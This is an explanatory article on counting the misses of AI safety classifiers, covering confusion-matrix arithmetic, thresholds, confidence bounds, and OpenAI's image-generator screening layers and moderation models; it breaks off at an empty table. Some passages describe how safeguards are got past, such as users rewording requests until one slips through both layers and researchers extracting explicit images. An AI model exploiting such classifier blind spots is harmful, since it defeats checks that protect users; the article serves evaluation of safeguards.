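# Measuring the false negative rate of AI safety classifiers before launch

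## How a safety classifier's misses are counted

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input, an output, a conversation or an account as belonging to a risk category or not. Companies run these classifiers alongside the AI model that answers the user, and rely on them to detect requests for weapons instructions, sexual images of children, users in a suicidal crisis, or users who are too young for the product. Every classifier misses some cases, and its false negative rate is the share of true cases it fails to flag. A company can estimate that rate before launch by gathering cases that belong to the risk category, running the classifier on them and counting the misses. Some companies have published the result, while others have published only part of it or nothing. For some products, outsiders counted the misses after release.

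The arithmetic is easy, but people use several different numbers to describe how good a classifier is. Most of them can look excellent even when the classifier misses a large part of what it is meant to catch.

### Where a classifier sits in a product

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) distinguishes the training that teaches a main model to respond safely from the safety classifiers the company puts around that model. A refusal comes from the main model, which has learned to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate model that returns a label, usually with a score, and doesn't write text for the user. Engineers can retrain it, replace it or switch it off without changing the main model, and they can test it alone on a file of examples.

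A classifier's label has no effect unless it triggers an action, such as a block, a warning or a crisis banner. The classifier and the action together make up a guardrail, though many papers use that word for the classifier alone. A guardrail can fail even when the label is correct, if the action doesn't follow.

A classifier can check the main model's input, its output, or the user's account. According to Google's guidance for developers, input classifiers are often a defence against people trying to get around a product's policies, and output classifiers are a further safeguard against harmful material that the model still produces. An account-level classifier can draw on many conversations, and it acts later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's image generator, describes an account-level review for biological misuse, which in some cases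 leads to suspension. A system that estimates a user's age also works at the account level.

Misses are counted the same way for traditional and newer classifiers. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the written policy, so it learns the policy only indirectly, from what the labellers marked as unsafe. In the newer approach, known as LLM-as-a-judge, a general language model is given the policy in its prompt and returns a verdict.

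### The four outcomes of a test

A test needs cases that people or another model have already labelled as harmful or harmless. These reference labels are judgements and can be wrong. If a harmful prompt was labelled harmless, the classifier's failure to flag it will count as a success.

Each case then falls into one of four categories, which Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains with the example of a spam filter. Suppose a company tests a safety classifier on 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and it flags 60 of the harmful prompts and 200 of the harmless ones.

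| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (260) | 60 true positives (TP) | 200 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged (9,740) | 40 false negatives (FN), the misses | 9,700 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures are all fractions built from these four counts, and they differ mainly in what goes under the line.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40 / 100 = 40% |
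| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 200 / 9,900 = 2.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 260 = 23% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 9,760 / 10,000 = 97.6% |

The false negative rate and recall add up to 100%, so if a company publishes one, readers can work out the other. Both are calculated using only harmful prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the missed-attack rate as the probability that a malicious prompt passes.

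This classifier is 97.6% accurate, but it lets through four in ten harmful prompts. A classifier that never flags anything would be 99% accurate, because it would get all 9,900 harmless prompts right. Google gives the same warning about accuracy in its machine-learning course, where a model that always predicts the common class scores 99% "despite being useless" when 1% of the data is positive.

Precision misleads in a different way, because it depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that consists of true cases. The same classifier, with its 60% recall and 2.0% false positive rate, has 97% precision if half the prompts are harmful but only about 3% if one in a thousand is. A vendor who tests on a balanced set can therefore truthfully report 97% precision for a classifier whose alarms will mostly be false when harmful prompts are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026)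 does a similar calculation for a detector that stops 90% of attacks in 100,000 hypothetical interactions, and finds that precision varies more than tenfold with prevalence. Even when the detector lets 99.9% of harmless interactions pass, only 47.4% of its alarms are real if one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

The false negative rate doesn't change with prevalence as long as the kinds of harmful prompts stay the same, which makes it more useful than precision for predicting how the classifier will perform in a product. It is also harder to measure once the product is live. Reviewers can calculate precision from the 260 flagged prompts, but the 40 misses are among 9,740 unflagged prompts that nobody reviews unless the company samples them.

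Many papers on guard models (models built to serve as safety classifiers) lead with the F1 score instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 33% in the example. F1 alone doesn't show how often a classifier misses harmful prompts, although *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, calls it a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists a guard model, LlamaGuard3-8B, with an F1 of 87.0, a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 80.0%, but leaves its false negative rate blank. Subtracting the recall from 100% gives a false negative rate of 20%, or one harmful prompt in five. A classifier with those precision and recall values swapped would have the same F1 but a false negative rate of 4.8%.

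Another summary figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold moves. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwan, uses this figure because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. That is reasonable for comparing two models, but a product runs at one threshold, and the area does not show how many misses occur there.

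### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, because the classifier flags less. The next table continues the example with invented counts for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
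|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 1,000 | 10% | 10.1% | 8.3% | 89.9% |
| Middle | 60 | 200 | 40% | 2.0% | 23% | 97.6% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 70% | 0.2% | 60% | 99.1% |

Accuracy and precision are both highest in the row where the classifier misses 70% of the harmful prompts. A team that tunes for either metric on data like this will move towards a classifier that rarely flags prompts.

A classifier's operating point is its false negative rate and false positive rate at the threshold in use, and neither rate means much without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares two small detectors of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks, a false negative rate of 0.2%, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which is too many for any product. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts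 but missed 92% of indirect injections, which are hidden in outside material such as a web page.

Some classifiers have no adjustable threshold. Jawad and colleagues point out that many deployed detectors return only a yes or no or a coarse severity level, and that many hosted language models don't expose their probabilities. Developers can still change a language model judge's error rates by rewording its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested one judge model with four different prompts. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. Its false negative rate therefore ranged from 89% to 7%, so editing the prompt can invalidate an earlier measurement.

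The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed attack can expose the whole system, while a false block mostly annoys a user. Jawad and colleagues conclude that a developer should fix the highest tolerable missed-attack rate and then let through as much harmless traffic as that limit allows. A common alternative is the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of recall and the share of harmless cases that pass. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses it to set what the paper calls the "optimal" threshold. That threshold is optimal if a one-point rise in the miss rate is exactly as bad as a one-point rise in the false alarm rate, which would be an odd assumption for a classifier meant to detect suicidal users or bioweapons requests.

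A company can also ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms by running classifiers in sequence. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers with high recall over the traffic and sends what they flag to a slower reasoning model. The small classifiers need high recall because the reasoning model can filter out their false alarms but never receives what they miss.

### How sure the number is

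Only the 100 harmful prompts among the example's 10,000 count towards the false negative rate. With 40 misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.) If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful and the classifier missed 4, the estimate would still be 40%, but the interval would run from about 12% to 74%. Adding 90,000 harmless prompts would not narrow it. The formula that Jawad and colleagues use, the Clopper–Pearson bound, depends on the number of malicious examples and the number of misses, but not on the size of the whole test set.

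The case that most tempts people to overclaim is a test with no misses. Suppose the true false negative rate is r. The chance that the classifier catches all of n independent true cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Find the r at which that chance falls to 5%, and any higher rate would have produced such a clean result less than one time in twenty. The answer is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use it when they reported a series of operations without complications, provided n was above 30.

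With 20 true cases and no misses, the rule puts the 95% upper bound at 15%, and the exact formula gives 13.9%, so the classifier may still miss one case in eight. With 300 true cases and no misses, the bound is 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a harmful result. If a classifier misses none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark, the exact formula gives a bound of 0.57%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error. That paper concerns false alarms by detectors of AI-written text, but it uses the same mathematics.

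Each miss raises the upper bound on the false negative rate. If a classifier misses 3 of 300 harmful examples, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. How low the bound should be before launch depends on how much harm a single miss can do.

A threshold can be set so that the classifier misses no harmful case in the test set. *Beyond Red-Teaming* reports an "optimal" threshold and a "pessimistic" one, which is the lowest score that any known harmful case received. Its test set has 100 harmful records, and none can score below the pessimistic threshold, so the false negative rate on that set is zero by construction. A new harmful case of the same kind would still score below it about 1% of the time on average, with a 95% upper bound of 3%, which matches the rule of three for 100 cases.

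All of this assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the product will meet. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that shared authorship or a shared prompt lineage can break the independence. If someone made 300 test prompts by rewording 20 originals, the effective sample size may be closer to 20. The team also has to fix the number of cases before anyone sees results, because adding cases until the rate looks good requires different statistics. A test of 300 blunt requests in English bounds the miss rate only for such requests. Kaur rightly treats resemblance as a separate condition from sample size, because adding more of the wrong prompts doesn't make the test more representative.

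True cases can be scarce even for a large company that has its own image generator. When OpenAI tested the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons before generating an image, 3,112 hostile prompts produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough to estimate recall. This was sensible, though repeated runs of one prompt are hardly independent cases.

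### One classifier and the whole safety stack

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of true cases of the risk that it misses. The safety stack is all of a product's safeguards, including the main model's own refusals. Its failure rate is usually the share of all test attempts that end with harmful content reaching the user, which happens only if the main model produces that content and every check misses it.

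A classifier's miss rate can rise while the share of all images that are forbidden and get through falls. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 on prompts designed to draw out forbidden images, and used a grading model's consensus over ten judgements as the reference label. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke policy, and the classifiers together missed 3.9% of those. In thinking mode, the classifiers missed 12.5%, but only 6.7% of the images broke policy, because the main model tends to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. The forbidden images that got through were therefore about 0.9% of all images in the standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Readers need both rates to see that the classifiers did worse in thinking mode without a larger share of forbidden images getting through.

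If a system's safety comes mostly from a well-behaved main model, a weak classifier can go unnoticed for as long as that model behaves well. This matters if the main model later changes.

The denominator matters in published figures for the same reason. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of hostile prompts to one of its two new image models ended with an unsafe image on the screen. This is a failure rate for the stack. Its denominator includes the 77.0% of prompts that led to a safe image, where the classifiers had no unsafe image to catch. Reading 1.09% as a false negative rate would therefore substantially understate how often the classifiers miss unsafe images. The figure also doesn't predict the failure rate in ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately hostile.

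Multiplying the miss rates of stacked classifiers gives the miss rate of the whole stack only if the classifiers fail independently. Two classifiers that each miss 20% of harmful requests will together miss 4% if their misses are independent. If both miss the same requests, such as those in a language that was rare in their training data, they will still miss 20% together.

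## The screening layers of OpenAI's image generator

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and published enough about it for readers to check whether its stacked classifiers fail independently. It ran two screening layers over the same forbidden images and reported the recall of each layer alone and of both together, for two modes of the product. In September it published results for the next version, Images 2.5, by policy area, but did not report the recall of either layer.

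### Three checks and two measured layers

A request to Images 2.0 has to get past three checks. In the prompt check, text classifiers judge the request before it reaches the image generator, and the product refuses any request they flag. In the input check, a separate model looks at all the text and images that go into the generator, including any photograph the user has uploaded. In the output check, the same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI calls this separate model a safety reasoning model. It takes images as well as text, and OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies. (It also enforces a biological-risk policy, which OpenAI tested on a different set of images.)

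The published results cover only the prompt check (the prompt layer) and the safety reasoning model's verdict on generated pictures (the image layer). They include no separate figure for the input check. This matters because OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as a new risk of Images 2.0, and a user who wants a fake picture of a real person may well start from a photograph.

The hostile prompts in OpenAI's test covered every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. In standard mode, 3,112 prompts produced 3,112 images. OpenAI had an automated grader, running with high reasoning effort, judge each image ten times, and used the consensus to identify the violating images. It treated these as the true cases and checked whether the prompt layer and the image layer would each have stopped them.

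The best feature of this design is that it scores both layers on every violating image. In the live product, a request that fails the prompt check never becomes an image, so nobody learns whether the output check would also have caught it. The test includes those cases, so it shows the overlap between the layers.

Under the same design, the prompt layer's recall is the share of violating images, rather than forbidden prompts, for which it would have flagged the prompt. The calculation therefore excludes even a plainly forbidden prompt if the resulting image was harmless.

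The test also contains no ordinary requests, so a prompt check that refused everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI gives no false positive rate for any layer.

### The results in the two modes

Thinking mode reasons and uses tools such as web search before it generates a picture. The next table gives OpenAI's counts for both modes, with Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals added.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
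|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| 95% interval for the combined false negative rate | 2.6% to 5.7% | 9.6% to 15.9% |
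| Safe outputs, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode has more than twice as many images because OpenAI ran its prompts again to collect more violating ones. At the pooled rate of 6.7%, the first run of 3,112 prompts would have produced about 208 violating images, with about 26 misses, and the interval for the miss rate would have been roughly 8% to 18%. The extra runs narrowed it to 9.6% to 15.9%, if every image is treated as independent. If repeated runs of a prompt always gave the same result, the 464 images would carry no more information than the original 208, so the correct interval lies somewhere between the two. Even the wider interval doesn't overlap the one for standard mode, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference between the modes.

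OpenAI decided to do the extra runs after seeing the first results. This probably didn't bias the estimate, because its stated reason was the small number of violating images, not poor recall.

### What thinking mode removes

Scaling the thinking-mode counts down to 3,112 images shows why its higher miss rate barely affects the share of safe outputs.

| Per 3,112 images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
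|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 208 |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 | 182 |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 26 |

Thinking mode produced about 477 fewer violating images, but the classifiers would have stopped nearly all of those anyway, so only about one fewer would have reached the user.

The most likely explanation is that the main model and the classifiers recognise the same obvious requests. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe pictures, so the requests that still lead to a forbidden image are probably harder for the classifiers to flag too. The fall in the prompt layer's recall from 77.2% to 47.8% fits this explanation, since OpenAI used prompts from the same test in both modes. On this reading, the classifiers receive a harder mix of cases but are no worse at judging any given image.

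Alternatively, some violations may enter after the prompt check has passed the request, because thinking mode can bring in material from the web and turn a short prompt into a detailed picture. OpenAI's totals don't separate the two explanations, but results matched by prompt would, by showing whether the 58 missed images came from the same prompts as the 27.

Thinking mode produces far fewer bad images upstream than standard mode, which OpenAI says improves safety. But the share that would reach a user is nearly the same, at 0.87% in standard mode (95% interval 0.57% to 1.26%) and 0.84% in thinking mode (0.63% to 1.08%). The benefit would appear if the classifiers failed. With every check switched off, 22.0% of these prompts would show the user a forbidden image in standard mode, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode.

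Other companies' generators differ in a similar way. *A Safety Report*, an outside comparison of AI models, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to alter prompts to make the picture safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through. On a public benchmark, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 40%. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the images tended to be highly toxic. A false negative rate doesn't reflect that severity, because it counts every forbidden image as one miss, however harmful. OpenAI didn't grade severity, so its 27 misses in standard mode could be worse or milder than the 58 in thinking mode.

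### Whether the layers miss the same images

In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If the two layers failed independently, 2.9% of violating images, or about 20, would get past both, and 27 actually did. In thinking mode, the image layer missed 23.1% and the prompt layer missed 52.2%. Independent failures would let 12.0%, or about 56 images, past both layers, and the actual number was 58.

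The layers were close to independent in both modes. In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those it missed. This suggests a mild tendency to miss the same cases, although the difference is borderline significant in a chi-square test (p is about 0.05). In thinking mode, the shares were 48% and 46%, which is no real difference.

The prompt layer checks the user's words and the image layer checks a picture, so a euphemism that gets past the prompt layer doesn't make the picture harder to flag. Two text classifiers checking the same prompt would probably miss the same violations much more often.

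The totals also pool every policy area, which can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose both layers miss 10% of violating images in one area and 50% in another, with equal numbers of images in each, and fail independently within each area. They would jointly miss 1% and 25%, an average of 13%. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would find that each layer misses 30%, expect 9% joint misses, and wrongly conclude that the layers share a blind spot. Pooling alone could explain the excess of 27 over 20. More importantly, pooling hides that the two layers together miss a quarter of the violating images in one area of the example. OpenAI gives no recall by area for Images 2.0, so its 3.9% could hide a similar disparity.

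Even if the two layers fail independently on a fixed list of prompts, a persistent user can keep rewording a request until one version passes both. If each new attempt had a 0.87% chance of producing a forbidden image and getting it through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Images 2.5 and the missing recall

OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 with two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI now describes the prompt check as a set of policy checks by a language model, whereas the April document described text classifiers. It also added an analysis of uploaded images together with their prompts to detect malicious edits. New recall figures for each layer would have shown whether these changes worked.

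OpenAI instead sorted every hostile prompt into one of three outcomes: the prompt led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked it, or an unsafe image would have appeared on the screen. The table gives the shares for Sunburst. Its last two columns show unsafe images shown as a share of unsafe images shown plus prompts blocked, the closest approximation to a false negative rate that these figures allow.

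| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Shown / (shown + blocked), Sunburst | Same ratio, Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% | 13.7% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
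| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% | 6.8% |

The ratio varies widely between areas. For sexual content, Sunburst's safeguards let through about one unsafe image for every 170 prompts they blocked, and for wrongdoing they let through more than one for every four. The gap is much smaller in the column of unsafe images shown (0.52% against 2.86%) because its denominator includes safe images.

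The ratio is only a proxy for the false negative rate, and it probably understates it. A true false negative rate would divide the misses by the number of unsafe images. OpenAI's "blocked" outcome covers all prompts that the safeguards stopped, which seems to include requests refused before the generator ran. Some of those requests would have produced a harmless picture, as most of the hostile prompts did for both models, so counting them as catches makes the denominator too big. If a quarter of Sunburst's blocked prompts would have ended harmlessly, the overall figure would rise from 4.7% to 6.2%. The ratio also doesn't measure the layers separately, so a prompt check that had become much weaker could go unnoticed if the output check made up for it.

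Some rows are probably based on very small counts. OpenAI gives only percentages, but those for sexual content fit one unsafe image in 193 prompts, and those for wrongdoing fit seven in 245, or multiples of these numbers. With the smallest counts that fit, the wrongdoing ratio is 7 out of 32, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 40%. The sexual-content ratio is 1 out of 173, with a 95% interval whose upper end is 3.2%. The perfect score for extremism fits 39 prompts, of which the safeguards blocked six. With no misses in six cases, the 95% upper bound on the ratio is 39%.

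OpenAI compared the new models with Images 2.0 on the same prompts and found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown in any area. It used the exact two-sided McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where two models had different outcomes. The test needs at least six such prompts to reach significance at the 5% level, even if they all favor the same model. If the counts are the smallest that fit the published figures, Images 2.0 showed four unsafe images in the sexual category, so even a successor that showed none would not have differed significantly.

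This weakens the reassurance about wrongdoing, where the share of unsafe images shown rose from 2.45% for Images 2.0 to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. OpenAI correctly notes that minor regressions are not statistically significant. But the smallest counts that fit these percentages are six, seven and eight images, and a test this size would not detect even a considerably larger regression.

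The rates in OpenAI's April and September documents aren't directly comparable, because the September test used a different set of results and reported its outcomes differently. Images 2.0 let an unsafe image through in 0.87% of attempts in April, in standard mode, and in 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline in September, but this near doubling doesn't mean that the product got worse. Sunburst's rate of 1.09% is also higher than the April figure, yet in OpenAI's own comparison on shared prompts, the new model let through fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0, though the difference wasn't significant.

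OpenAI also warns that its findings apply to a fixed set of hostile prompts. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that researchers at the company White Circle found it much easier to get explicit images from Images 2.5 than from its predecessor. OpenAI's table for sexual content puts the two models in the opposite order.

### Images 2.6

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, less than two months after Images 2.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6 and describes it as covering model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Two launch reports, Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026), cover features and prices but no safety results.

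Images 2.6 can make animated GIFs, which it builds from a sheet of sequential frames, so a test of the safeguards has to include animations. Recall on still pictures is weak evidence about recall on animations, because one frame in a long sequence may break policy, or a movement may be obscene even if every frame looks harmless. ETV Bharat reports that the product can also keep reference images for later use. This makes it more important to test the input check, the only check without a published figure for Images 2.0.

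Developers can also use what Mediasat calls a complexity parameter to set how much planning the model does before it generates an image. In Images 2.0, the mode with reasoning had a combined miss rate three times that of the mode without it. Planning in Images 2.6 may work differently, but reporting a single miss rate for all settings would need some justification.

Even a small false negative rate matters because the generator makes so many images. Mediasat reports OpenAI's figure of 4 billion a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the developer interface. If one request in 10,000 (an invented rate) were as hostile as the test prompts, and 1% of those got through, users would receive about 4,000 forbidden images a week.

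### When the grader is wrong

All of these rates depend on the automated grader, and OpenAI acknowledges in its September document that automated policy labels may contain errors. The effect on the rates depends on the kind of error. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 images truly violate policy, and a classifier flags 90 of them and none of the 900 harmless ones, so its true false negative rate is 10%.

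| What the grader gets wrong | Violating images, by the grader's count | Misses among them | Measured false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Overlooks 10 violating images, 1 of which the classifier also missed | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Overlooks 10 violating images, 8 of which the classifier also missed | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Marks 18 harmless images as violating | 118 | 28 | 23.7% |

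A grader that overlooks violating images at random barely changes the measured false negative rate, because it removes the classifier's catches and misses in proportion. But when the grader and the classifier tend to overlook the same images, those misses drop out of the test and the measured rate is too low. This is a serious concern when both are language models from one company working from similar policies. False alarms by the grader raise the measured rate, because a harmless image that the grader flags and the classifier correctly passes is counted as a miss.

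The grader's false alarms distort the measured false negative rate most when violating images are rare, as in thinking mode. If OpenAI's grader wrongly marked just 0.5% of harmless images as violating, and the classifiers passed them all, about 33 of the 58 misses in thinking mode would be grader mistakes. The true false negative rate would then be about 5.8% instead of 12.5%. In standard mode, about 12 of the 27 misses would disappear, and the rate would fall from 3.9% to 2.2%. If instead 0.5% of the images that the grader passed in thinking mode were really violating, and the classifiers had passed them too, the true rate would be about 18%. A grader error of half a percentage point in either direction would therefore move the rate outside its confidence interval. OpenAI's figures don't show how large the grader's error is.

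Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes some kinds of error. If each judgement were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the ten would be wrong only about once in 7,000 images. But all ten judgements come from the same grader applying the same policy to the same image, so if the grader misreads the policy or doesn't recognise a symbol, it will probably make the same mistake ten times.

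The measured false negative rate also depends on what "consensus" means, which OpenAI doesn't define. If all ten judgements had to agree, the same 10% error rate would leave only 35% of truly violating images labelled as violating. Those would tend to be the most obvious ones, which the classifiers are also most likely to catch, so a strict rule would probably lower the measured rate.

Images are particularly prone to this sort of disagreement. *SafetyPairs* (2026) notes that a small change, such as an insulting gesture or a symbol, can turn a harmless picture into a forbidden one, and that existing image datasets have only broad labels. Its method uses an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature that makes one of them break the policy. A test team could run its grader on such pairs before relying on it. If the grader gave both pictures the same label,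 the team would have found the kind of mistake that ten repeated judgements can't fix.

Human reviewers could resolve much of the uncertainty in the Images 2.0 results with little work. Several people could examine each of the 85 images that both layers missed across the two modes and determine how many the grader had wrongly flagged as violations. Finding the violations that the grader and the classifiers all missed would take more work, because reviewers would have to sample from the nearly 9,000 images that the grader passed.

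## Moderation services and open guard models

OpenAI could test the screening layers of its image generator on that generator's own pictures. A small team that adds a chatbot to a homework site, for example, usually uses a classifier that someone else trained. The team can send each message to a moderation service, which runs the classifier on the vendor's machines, or download an open guard model and run it locally. Either way, the team has to start from the vendor's published figures, which often omit the false negative rate.

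### OpenAI's information sheet for omni-moderation

OpenAI's free moderation service for developers uses a model called omni-moderation, which accepts text and images. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. A team in a hurry will probably act on the flags.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one performance figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It doesn't give the score threshold for flagging each category or the recall at that threshold.

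The area under the precision-recall curve, A, averages over all thresholds, so it describes the classifier's scores rather than its flags at any one threshold. It still gives a lower bound on what the scores can achieve. Precision can't exceed 1, so the part of the curve below some recall r adds at most r to the area. The part above r must add at least A − r, so the average precision there is at least (A − r)/(1 − r). This bound equals one half when r = 2A − 1. At some threshold, the classifier therefore catches at least a fraction 2A − 1 of the true cases, and at least half of its flags are correct.

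| Category | Published area | Recall that some threshold must reach with at least half its flags correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | 90% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 74% |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | 68% |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.826 | 65% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 | 35% |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 | 27% |

These are worst cases, and the real curves are probably a good deal better. But nothing shows that the flag uses the threshold in the last column. Even with an area under the curve of 0.950, a flag set at a very high score could miss most sexual content.

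Even comparing the categories is risky. A classifier that assigned scores at random would have an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the prevalence of true cases in the test set, so rare categories tend to get lower areas. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases each category has, so threatening harassment may have a low area because it is hard to detect or only because it is rare in the test data.

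The tests are also old and narrow. OpenAI ran them on datasets available when it released the model on 26 September 2024, about 20 months before the date on the sheet, and warns that the tests don't cover more recent datasets or models. The areas are for text only, although six of the categories also accept images. OpenAI reports better accuracy than the previous model across forty languages, but the sheet has no figures by language.

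A developer can conclude that the scores carried information about each category, at least for text like that in the public datasets of 2024. This is useful because the service returns the scores, so a team with a few hundred labelled messages of its own can choose a threshold and count the misses. The team can't conclude from the public datasets how many messages from suicidal users the flag will miss.

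### F1 and gpt-oss-safeguard

Open guard models more often come with an F1 score, which at least describes a single operating point. But F1 doesn't determine the false negative rate either, because swapping precision and recall leaves it unchanged. A classifier with an F1 of 0.80 may miss 28% of true cases (precision 0.90, recall 0.72) or only 10% (precision 0.72, recall 0.90).

In general, an F1 of F is compatible with any recall from F/(2 − F) to 1. For an F1 of 0.80, the false negative rate can be anything from 0% to 33%. Some researchers instead use F2, which gives recall more weight. The two classifiers have F2 scores of 0.75 and 0.86, so F2 at least distinguishes them. *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting a safety system to new policies, reports both F2 and recall, and recall is the more useful of the two.

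OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a pair of open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that judge content against a policy written by the developer. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to an open-source chatbot, the larger model scores 79.3% and the smaller 79.9%. The report doesn't split these scores into precision and recall. By the formula above, the false negative rate could be as high as 29% on the first dataset and about 34% on the second, or close to zero on either.

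OpenAI's internal test is harder still to interpret. The models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label on every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on each one is unclear. If there were 15 policies and the model's errors on them were independent, it would need 95% accuracy on each to score 46.3%. With five policies, it would need only about 86%. The errors could also be mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

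OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples have done better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers consider training one for more complex risks. It also warns that the models may be too slow and expensive to run on everything. The small classifiers that OpenAI uses to get around this also miss some harmful content, and the report doesn't measure how much.

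A reader skimming this report could also take the wrong numbers from it, because eight of its ten tables cover the models used as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. One table lists 0.835 beside "self-harm/intent" for the smaller model. This is the share of the model's own replies that were not unsafe, so it doesn't measure how many suicidal messages the model would detect.

### Recall beside the false positive rate

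Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open models on 79,331 English text samples, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. They ranked the models by recall because they considered a miss more harmful than a false alarm. The false positive rates in the next table are calculated from their published recall and precision.

| Model (maker) | Rank by recall | Recall | False negative rate | False positive rate |
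|---|---|---|---|---|
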